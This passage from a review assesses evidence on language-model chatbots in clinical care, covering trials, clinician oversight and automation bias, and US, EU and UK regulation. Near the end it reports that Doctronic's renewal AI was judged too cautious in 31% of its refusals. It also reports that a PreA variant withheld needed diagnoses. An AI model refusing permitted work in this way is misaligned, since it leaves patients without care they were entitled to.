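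AMIE may also have influenced some of the final diagnoses that the researchers used to grade it. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it relied on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list beforehand. In 57% of the 44 surveys from clinicians who had seen the transcript, the clinician said the chat had probably or definitely changed what they did. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in the cases without a confirming test, as one would expect if it had influenced the diagnoses, but those cases may just have been easier. The 46 cases with a confirming test are better evidence, and AMIE's accuracy remained high in them.

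The researchers then compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians'. For each case, three physicians rated both without being told which were AMIE's. To hide the source, the team cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and used Gemini to put both plans into the same format. This mostly worked, since the raters identified the source correctly in only 59% of cases.

AMIE and the clinicians did not differ significantly in the quality of their diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe their plans were. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. AMIE did well to come this close, since it couldn't examine patients and had no connection to the clinic's records. But the clinicians had access to AMIE's list of diagnoses, which may have improved theirs. With only 98 cases, the study could also have missed a real difference in safety.

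Cost and practicality matter to patients too, because someone who can't afford a recommended scan, or can't get to it, may end up with no care at all. AMIE's weakness in these areas did no damage in the clinic because nobody acted on its plans. For the same reason, the plans' safety rating is based on physicians reading them, not on what happened to patients.

### A randomised trial of pre-visit interviews

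Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a similar idea on a much larger scale, with a control group. Their chatbot, PreA, runs on a small OpenAI model from the GPT-4 generation. It interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist, then writes a report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Many patients in China go straight to a hospital without a referral, so the specialist often starts with almost no information about them.

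The trial took place at two hospitals in western China, with 111 specialists. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff or not use it, and analysed data from 2,069 of them. Unlike the patients who used AMIE, those who used PreA did so on their own phones. More than a third of the patients had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan. This trial also excluded people with psychological disorders.

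Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA without help from staff and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with 4 seconds for the control group's, so they saved about 24% of their time in total. Patients didn't save time, because they first spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot. Help from staff made no significant difference, which suggests that most patients could use PreA by themselves.

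On five-point scales, patients who used PreA alone rated ease of communication at 3.99, compared with 3.44 in the control group. Specialists rated the reports' value for coordinating care at 3.69 for the PreA-only group and 1.73 for the control group. The difference in specialists' ratings is weak evidence of PreA's quality, because the control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Patients also knew whether they had used the chatbot, which could have affected their ratings.

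Tao and colleagues also checked whether doctors were simply adopting PreA's conclusions. An automated classifier couldn't reliably distinguish doctors' notes about PreA patients from their notes about other patients. This is reassuring, although doctors saw the report on the patient's phone, which was meant to stop them copying it. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the doctors' in about two-thirds of the cases checked and disagreed outright in fewer than 6%. In the remaining cases, the doctors had written nothing to compare.

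Before the trial, the team used patients simulated by a language model to choose between two versions of PreA. They had refined one with help from patients, health workers and doctors, and further trained the other on 515 recordings of local consultations. The second version picked up the habits of hurried doctors, including an unfriendly tone, and in 30% of 300 cases it failed to give a diagnosis when one was needed. Simulation works well for this kind of choice because a team can reject a bad version before any patient uses it.

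This is strong evidence that PreA shortens consultations in crowded hospitals. But the main outcomes were time and ratings, and a three-minute consultation could be shorter because the doctor was better prepared or because they asked less. To find out which, researchers would need to follow the patients and check whether doctors missed anything. Even if the researchers had done this and found no serious harm among the 691 people who used PreA alone, they could have ruled out only rates above about 0.4%, by the rule of three.

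### Trials that measured symptoms

Mental health trials come closer to measuring whether patients are better off, because researchers can track symptoms with questionnaires over a few weeks. The best-known is a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, which its developers reported in 2025. It enrolled 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks and the rest went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list.

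That difference is substantial, but Brodeur and colleagues note that staff monitored all of Therabot's responses and contacted patients if a response was inappropriate or raised a safety concern. The result therefore doesn't show that an unmonitored chatbot would be safe for people with the same conditions.

The waiting list is also a weak comparison. People who get a new treatment may improve because they expect to, or because they get regular attention, and those on a waiting list get neither benefit. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the plan for a review of such studies, warns that researchers often compare a highly engaging chatbot with something minimal, such as a little educational material, which can make the chatbot look more effective than it is.

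Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, used a better design, randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Comparing the two chatbots can show whether one designed for therapy does more than a general one that people already have. However, with about 60 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more, so it would probably have missed a small difference between the chatbots.

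Older research on mental health chatbots can't show that LLMs are safe for patients. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* points out that most of the chatbots in earlier, encouraging reviews chose from replies that people had written in advance. Unlike an LLM, those chatbots couldn't invent a harmful answer.

Trials for long-term physical illness are at an earlier stage. Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned adults with osteoporosis to learn self-management from a chatbot or through traditional health education (*Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*). They describe the trial as a test of feasibility and preliminary effectiveness. Showing that a chatbot prevents fractures would take far more people and probably years of follow-up.

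### How many patients a safety trial needs

Serious harm is rare in primary care, so a trial has to be very large to detect a change in it. Suppose that 0.4% of patients have a serious event under usual care, such as an emergency admission for a condition that someone should have caught earlier, and that a chatbot lowers this to 0.3%. The number of patients needed in each arm of the trial is approximately:

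n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.004 and 0.003. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The first part comes to about 7.85, the part in square brackets to 0.006975 and the denominator to 0.000001. The trial would therefore need about 55,000 patients per arm, or 110,000 in total. For a 90% chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 73,000 per arm.

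The Boston clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the AMIE study, so even if every patient took part, the trial would need about 76 clinics of that size for the same length of time.

Researchers can make a trial smaller by measuring a more common outcome or enrolling patients at higher risk. The rates in this table are invented, but the numbers of patients follow from them by the same formula.

| Outcome | Usual care | With chatbot | Patients per arm |
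|---|---|---|---|
| Serious event, ordinary patients | 0.4% | 0.3% | 55,000 |
| Serious event, high-risk patients | 4% | 3% | 5,300 |
| Return visit for the same problem | 10% | 8% | 3,200 |

Both shortcuts have drawbacks. A fall in return visits wouldn't show that fewer people had been seriously harmed, and some return visits are a sign of good care. A trial in high-risk patients would provide an answer sooner, but researchers often exclude these patients to keep early studies safe. A team would therefore need good evidence from supervised studies of such patients to justify the trial.

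Trials can measure health outcomes, as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* showed with 9,691 patients in Kenya, although clinicians rather than patients used the model. For patient-facing systems, the most promising project may be a partnership between Google and Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes plans to test conversational AI with patients across the country. Recruiting thousands of people is easier through online care than at a single clinic, and random assignment would provide the control group that the Boston study lacked. The trial's ability to detect serious harm will depend on how many patients it recruits and how long it follows them.

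## Clinician supervision as a safeguard

Health services that use LLMs usually let the model advise or draft and leave the decision to a clinician. This protects patients only if the clinician notices the model's mistakes, accepts its good advice and has time to do both. These conditions partly conflict. A clinician who accepts nearly every suggestion benefits from the model's good advice but also passes on nearly all of its mistakes. One who checks every line may work no faster than without the model.

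### The Kenyan trial

The best evidence on whether this arrangement helps patients comes from a Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). It took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to Penda Health, a social enterprise. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree.

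In the LLM group, a tool called AI Consult sent the officer's notes, without identifying details, to GPT-4o during each consultation. It showed a green signal for no problems, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones, along with advice on diagnosis and treatment. The advice appeared automatically, and officers could ignore it. The control group used the same record system with AI Consult switched off.

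The researchers randomly assigned the 103 officers rather than the patients, because an officer could not easily set aside what they had learned from the LLM when seeing the next patient. Fifty-two officers had AI Consult and 51 did not. The trial enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which group a patient was in phoned 3 and 14 days after the visit to ask about treatment failure, which meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering an adverse event such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians, who also didn't know the patient's group, made the final judgement on each reported event.

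Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the LLM and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the LLM (odds ratio 0.77), with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher (0.55 to 1.08). In absolute terms, the best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

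The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it couldn't settle whether there was a smaller benefit. Penda already audited its clinics regularly, which probably left less room for improvement than in many other places. Fourteen patients in the LLM group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital, and reviewers blamed none of these events on the LLM. The paper's abstract goes too far in calling the assistance safe, because these numbers are far too small to rule out rare harm, as the researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

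### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, with an odds ratio of about 1.08 for the LLM, while the adjusted figure favours the LLM. They probably differ because the two groups of officers weren't spread evenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the LLM and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, 90 saw an officer with the LLM and 585 saw one without it.

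If treatment fails more often at one clinic because its patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse regardless of the LLM's effect. This table uses invented numbers to show how this imbalance can reverse a result.

| | Failures without LLM | Failures with LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 12 of 300 (4%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 7 of 700 (1%) | 1 of 200 (0.5%) |
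| Both clinics | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

The LLM group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients went to the clinic where failure is common. The adjusted analysis corrects for this by allowing the underlying failure rate to differ by clinic and by officer.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it relies on a statistical model, and the data include only 196 failures across 16 clinics and 103 officers. The trial's estimates favoured the LLM at 14 of the 16 clinics. However, the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each clinic had been estimated separately.

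### Better notes, but similar prescribing

The LLM improved the officers' records. Reviewers rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and officers with the LLM had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But officers could copy text from AI Consult into the record, so some of the improvement may come from the LLM's writing rather than the officers' thinking.

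Prescribing did not clearly change. The odds ratio was 0.86 for correct use of antibiotics and 0.76 for incorrect use of malaria drugs. Both intervals were wide, especially the one for malaria drugs (0.17 to 3.43), so the trial could easily have missed a real difference. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the LLM. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

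### Good advice that clinicians set aside

The effect on patients may have been small partly because officers often didn't act on the advice. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in another 424, or about 92% in total. They rated it as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42.

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers judged 71.6% of the officers' responses unjustified. Even if all 195 responses that fully followed the advice were unjustified, that leaves 521 of the 716 unjustified responses in which officers followed it only partly or not at all. In at least 439 of those, the advice was safe or mostly safe. Officers wrongly accepted unsafe advice in at most 42 cases, so in this sample they failed to fully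 follow good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

However, the reviewers had only the records, while the officers saw the patients in person. An officer may have skipped a test because the patient couldn't pay for it, without recording the reason. The review also covered only red alerts, so it doesn't show how often AI Consult gave a green signal to a wrong diagnosis.

Doctors have made similarly little use of good advice in experiments. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. On six vignettes, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians, so those with access would have done better by copying its answers, at least on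 these vignettes.

### Wrong advice that clinicians accepted

The opposite failure is automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. The most direct test with an LLM is a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians worked through six invented vignettes and could choose to consult GPT-4o. For one group, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in GPT-4o's suggestions.

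According to NEJM Clinician's summary of one study, about 70% of the physicians consulted the AI model, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so training of that length doesn't remove the problem.

How often doctors follow wrong advice is harder to measure, because they sometimes make the same mistake by themselves. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often each happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. An AI assistant produced possible diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some.

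When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases. Doctors who couldn't see it did so in 38.8%, presumably because doctors and models both get difficult cases wrong. Only the difference, about 17 percentage points, can be attributed to seeing the suggestion, and it could be due to chance.

The assistant did more good than harm. Doctors had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it, though consultations took 10.7% longer with it. The comparison favors the assistant because the doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up. One of the researchers also worked for the company that made the assistant.

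*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment with much larger effects, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped build trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%. The experiment did not use an LLM, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so these rates may not apply to drafts or written advice.

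Other evidence is more encouraging. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. When the tool was wrong, its fluent explanations lowered lay people's accuracy by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy stayed steady.

Physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. This suggests that having doctors record a diagnosis first would be a simple safeguard, although it would use up some of the time the tool is meant to save. AI Consult already worked somewhat like this, since it responded to notes an officer had entered. That may be one reason the Kenyan officers were more likely to ignore it than to follow it blindly.

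Clinicians probably can't rely on their own sense of whether the AI has helped. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI's influence higher than did the students whose accuracy didn't change.

### Drafted replies to patients

Patients now send doctors so many messages through online portals that some health systems have an LLM draft the replies. Clinicians mostly don't use the drafts. In a large New York health system, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The system drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of messages never received a reply, so staff had extra text to look at for no benefit.

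*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 AI-drafted messages at Stanford. Clinicians had used 132 of them. An LLM judge found an average of 0.27 errors per draft among those they used and 0.69 among those they didn't. Clinicians therefore seem to reject many of the bad drafts, especially those with obvious faults such as the wrong patient's name or an unanswered question.

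Clinicians may be worse at spotting omissions. A slightly larger share of the errors in the drafts they used were omissions, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care or to say which symptoms should prompt a return. But the used drafts contained only 36 errors, so each of these differences may reflect only one or two errors. The judge also graded the drafts, not the messages that clinicians sent.

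A physician who checked 100 of the Stanford drafts found errors in 57, but that isn't the overall error rate because the team chose half of the 100 from drafts that software had flagged. An earlier experiment gives a better idea of how often sending a draft without checking it could be dangerous. Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* found that 7.7% of GPT-4's replies to simulated questions from cancer patients posed a safety risk if a doctor sent them unedited, and 58% were safe and usable as they stood.

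In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee et al., 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery, either by writing the answers themselves or by editing GPT-4o's drafts. Writing took 52 seconds per answer on average and editing took 28. The surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. Those took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing from scratch, so almost all the time savings came from the drafts they left unchanged.

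Leaving the drafts unchanged was usually reasonable. Other surgeons rated the edited set as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than the handwritten answers, which were much shorter. Some drafts needed correcting, such as one that told patients that no needle goes into the eye during the operation. Surgeons also left in some advice they disagreed with. One would normally tell patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but kept the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

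Longer or poorer draft replies may save clinicians no time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes research on 146,000 conversations with primary care doctors, reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), estimates editing work by comparing the content of drafts with clinicians' replies, a less direct measure than timing doctors. Dartmouth also reports that physicians who work with one of the researchers put the time saved at about 25% for shorter messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, also found inconsistent time savings, though many clinicians felt less burdened.

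### Cardiologists with AMIE

AI assistance had clearer benefits in a study of a difficult specialty. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) used Google's AMIE to advise cardiologists, not to interview patients. They used the records of 107 past patients at a Stanford clinic for inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each case from the test results, and one of them, chosen at random, received AMIE's written assessment and could ask AMIE questions.

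Specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE. They preferred the assisted one in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest a tie. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones, and important content missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

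The improvement was in managing patients and choosing further tests. The specialists had no clear preference on diagnosis or on whether to refer the patient to a specialist centre. They also criticised some assisted assessments for excessive detail and "diagnostic overreach", which could lead to unnecessary tests in a real clinic.

The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's assessments, including a feature of the heart muscle that didn't appear in the scan report. O'Sullivan and colleagues find it reassuring that the cardiologists caught most of AMIE's hallucinations. But the study counted only the hallucinations they reported, so it can't show how many they missed. The lower error rate in the finished assessments is better evidence that combining cardiologists with AMIE worked. The cardiologists reported saving time in half of the cases, but this too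 is their own estimate.

This study measured the quality of written assessments, and the Kenyan officers also did better on that measure. Nobody used the cardiologists' assessments to treat patients, and the cardiologists couldn't take a history or examine anyone. The study is good evidence that an LLM can help a generalist write a better plan for a rare disease. But the Kenyan result is a reason to wait for data on patient outcomes before assuming that better plans improve health.

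### Checking every answer, checking later and checking a sample

Clinicians can check every answer before it reaches the patient, check answers afterwards, or check only some of them. The table shows the estimated time each approach would take for 1,000 drafted replies, based on the surgeons' average of 28 seconds per draft. More complicated questions would take longer.

| Form of checking | Clinician time | Errors it can catch |
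|---|---|---|
| Every reply before sending | 7.8 hours | Any error the clinician notices, before it can do harm |
| Every reply afterwards | 7.8 hours | The same errors, plus some that only later events reveal |
| Replies that software flags, before sending | 1.5 hours | Errors the software recognises |
| A random 5% afterwards | 23 minutes | Faults that recur often |

Of these methods, only checking every answer gives a clinician a chance to stop each error before it reaches a patient. This took the most physician time in the AMIE clinic study, where a physician watched every chat live. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tests a less time-consuming version with actors as patients. The model takes the history but gives no individual advice until a physician has reviewed the case and authorised the diagnosis and plan. The physician can do this later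 and review several cases in a row, but the patient has to wait. A busy physician may also start approving cases without reading them properly.

If clinicians check advice after it is sent, patients can have an immediate answer. This works for mistakes that take time to cause harm, provided the service can still reach the patient. A doctor who reads Saturday's chats on Monday can correct advice about a diet, but by then the woman with the sore calf may have spent the weekend with an untreated clot. A later reviewer may also know what happened next. The follow-up calls in Kenya could reveal missed diagnoses that had looked reasonable on the day. A system that prescribes without a physician would have to rely on later checks like these.

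Reviewing a random sample of replies takes little time and is a good way to find common faults. If 1% of replies contain a certain mistake, a reviewer who reads 50 replies a day has a 39% chance of seeing it on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. But 95% of the patients who receive a bad reply will get no correction. Random samples are also poor at finding rare faults. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda checked 100 randomly chosen cases soon after introducing an early version of AI Consult. A check of that size would have about a 10% chance of including a fault that affects 1 case in 1,000.

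Software can instead select which drafts to review. Chen and colleagues built an LLM checker that compares each draft with clinicians' past replies to similar messages. It flagged 307 of the 1,570 drafts, or about one in five. In the 100 drafts that a physician also checked, it found 59 of the 102 errors the physician identified and raised 75 that the physician hadn't. It probably misses a larger share in ordinary use, because the 100 included an unusually high number of flagged drafts. It was particularly weak at detecting breaches of a clinic's own procedures, which staff often don't write down. It could help a clinician decide which drafts to read most carefully, but it isn't reliable enough to let the rest go out unread.

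Sharma and colleagues suggest that nurses or patient counsellors could check routine answers and pass risky or unclear ones to doctors. They also recommend periodic audits of these checks. A hospital that only records a clinician's approval of each draft can't tell whether the clinician read it carefully. Penda's officers supervised AI Consult in every consultation, but only a separate review of 1,000 alerts showed how often the officers set aside good advice.

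## Regulation, liability and monitoring after release

When no clinician checks a model's answers, patients depend on regulators, courts and the developer's own monitoring. In the United States the strictest safety rules apply only to medical devices, and whether software counts as one depends largely on what its maker says it is for.

### Intended use and its exemptions

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA judges intended use mainly from labels and advertising, though it can also consider the product's design and how the maker distributes it. Two companies could therefore sell the same model under different rules if one advertises it for detecting blood clots and the other only for explaining health topics.

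Congress has excluded some health software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers software intended solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle and unrelated to any disease, according to *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims that the FDA accepts as general wellness, such as helping people lose weight, manage stress or improve the flow of "qi".

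Another exclusion, created by the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, covers some clinical decision support, which is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency now applies it. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's notes, and, as the training organisation CITI Program puts it, support the clinician's decision without driving it. Finally, the clinician must be able to review the basis for the advice independently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the reason, which is that the clinician should not "rely primarily"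 on the software.

That last condition concerns only whether clinicians can check a suggestion. In experiments, doctors have often followed wrong suggestions that they were free to question.

The table shows how these rules would probably apply to four products that the woman with the sore calf, or her doctor, might use.

| Product | Stated purpose | Probable US status |
|---|---|---|
| App that suggests calf stretches | Fitness | Not a device |
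| Software that shows her doctor possible causes and the evidence for each | Decision support | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| App that tells her whether she has a clot | Diagnosis | Device |
| General chatbot that answers the same question | Information, not diagnosis | Not treated as a device so far |

The chatbot doesn't fit either exclusion well, because its user isn't a clinician and her question is about a disease. CITI Program says that decision support for patients and caregivers generally counts as a device. The chatbot avoids regulation as a device mainly because its maker says it isn't for diagnosis and the FDA has not challenged that description. This gives weaker legal protection than an exemption, since the agency could change its approach without a new law.

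### What the FDA has decided about generative AI

So far it has decided very little. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance documents on both exclusions without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the commissioner presented them as a way to promote AI innovation.

In August the agency published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes its main proposal, which is to judge risk on two scales: how far the software directs or takes an action, and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. A chatbot that lists causes of a swollen calf would rank low on the first scale, one that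 tells the woman to stay at home would rank higher, and one that cancels her scan would rank higher still. All three could rank high on the second scale, because a missed clot can be fatal.

The paper's approach to testing before release draws on how physicians qualify. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes a "competency assessment" in which benchmarking without patients is followed by confirmation in clinical use. Benchmarking alone would repeat the weaknesses of existing benchmarks, so the assessment's value would depend largely on how demanding the clinical confirmation is.

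The paper doesn't settle when a chatbot becomes a device or how much evidence each level of risk would require. Covington points out that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance took years to follow. The new paper had received more than 500 comments by the autumn, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The FDA has not cleared a patient-facing LLM. After the August paper came out, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. This is consistent with the FDA's clearance of Aidoc's imaging tools, which run on a foundation model but only flag scans. A few generative tools, including one from Aidoc that drafts X-ray reports, have "breakthrough" status, which gives them priority in review but doesn't authorise them.

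Some patients may use a generative AI device before the FDA has authorised one. The FDA (2026) chose the first company for its TEMPO pilot in July. The pilot lets selected manufacturers collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

### Wide access without a trial

A chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people without a trial if its maker describes it as not for diagnosis or treatment. A company that claims its product diagnoses disease must first give the FDA evidence. Most AI devices the FDA has cleared have not been tested in a randomised trial either, but their makers did have to define a task, measure how well the product does it and submit the results.

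There are good reasons not to require this of every chatbot. People already read about illness in books and on websites, and nobody has to run a trial before publishing a page about blood clots. Many people also have no doctor they can easily ask. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents developers and other businesses, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly designed rules would delay access to useful tools and discourage investment.

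Regulatory review can also delay access to better models. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant to free users in March 2026 and the better GPT-5.5 Instant in May. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application using no more than 90 days of its own review time, so a full review of each model could have kept people on the worse model for longer.

However, a disclaimer in the terms of use saying that the advice is not a diagnosis doesn't change the words the woman with the sore calf reads. The rules also give companies a reason to avoid medical claims. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools now on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

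Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA, in a discussion paper, is considering stricter controls for patient-facing functions because lay users are less able to spot errors. This reasoning points towards more control of consumer products, but at present the products with the least supervision also face the fewest rules. The comparison with a website is fair for a chatbot that gives general explanations, but much weaker for one that reads someone's lab results and tells them what to do next.

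### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies on the maker's stated purpose, so a general chatbot can stay outside it. It is stricter than the US rules on software with a stated medical purpose. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally falls in class IIa or higher, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. Unlike the US, the EU has no general exemption for software whose advice a clinician can check.

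The EU's AI Act adds requirements for medical AI that needs such an assessment, including risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. These requirements don't yet apply in late 2026. They were due to take effect in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. The Act's rules for general-purpose models already apply, whatever a chatbot's stated purpose. Developers must document their models, and those with the most powerful ones must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but the rules don't require developers to show that the medical advice is sound.

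In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies 2002 regulations, based on older EU law, that put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where makers declare their own compliance. The MHRA plans to move some of this software into higher classes, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. It wrote in a 2023 blog post that an LLM is likely to be a medical device if a developer adapts it or directs it to a medical purpose, but not if it is a general model sold without medical claims. An app that offers diagnoses to people in London therefore has to follow device rules, while ordinary ChatGPT can answer the same medical questions without following them.

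### State laws on health chatbots

Several US states have passed narrower laws, mostly about mental health and honesty. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, though licensed therapists can still use AI for administrative work. Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental healthcare. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' health information.

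California has gone further on disclosure. Since 2025, clinics that send patients AI-written clinical messages have had to say so, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. Since January 2026, developers have not been allowed to imply that a chatbot's advice comes from a licensed health professional. Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

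These laws could stop a chatbot from posing as a doctor, but none requires a developer to measure how often its chatbot fails to recognize an emergency.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is the first state to let AI renew prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules for one to three years while a company tests a product. In January 2026 it agreed to do this for Doctronic, whose chatbot can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The list includes psychiatric drugs and birth control but no controlled substances or injections, and the chatbot cannot start a patient on a new drug or change a treatment.

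ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how Doctronic's chatbot handles prescription renewals. After the patient proves their identity, the chatbot asks about their medications and medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor.

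The pilot addresses a real problem. Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that only licensed prescribers can renew prescriptions, that they are often not paid for this work, and that many long-term prescriptions change little over time.

During the first phase a physician approves every renewal, so the AI has not yet acted alone. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, this phase covers 250 patients, and physicians will check the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, which would leave the other 90% without any review.

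According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the rest, bringing the share approved by at least one physician to 97%. When the AI declined to renew, physicians thought it was right in 69% of cases and too cautious in 31%.

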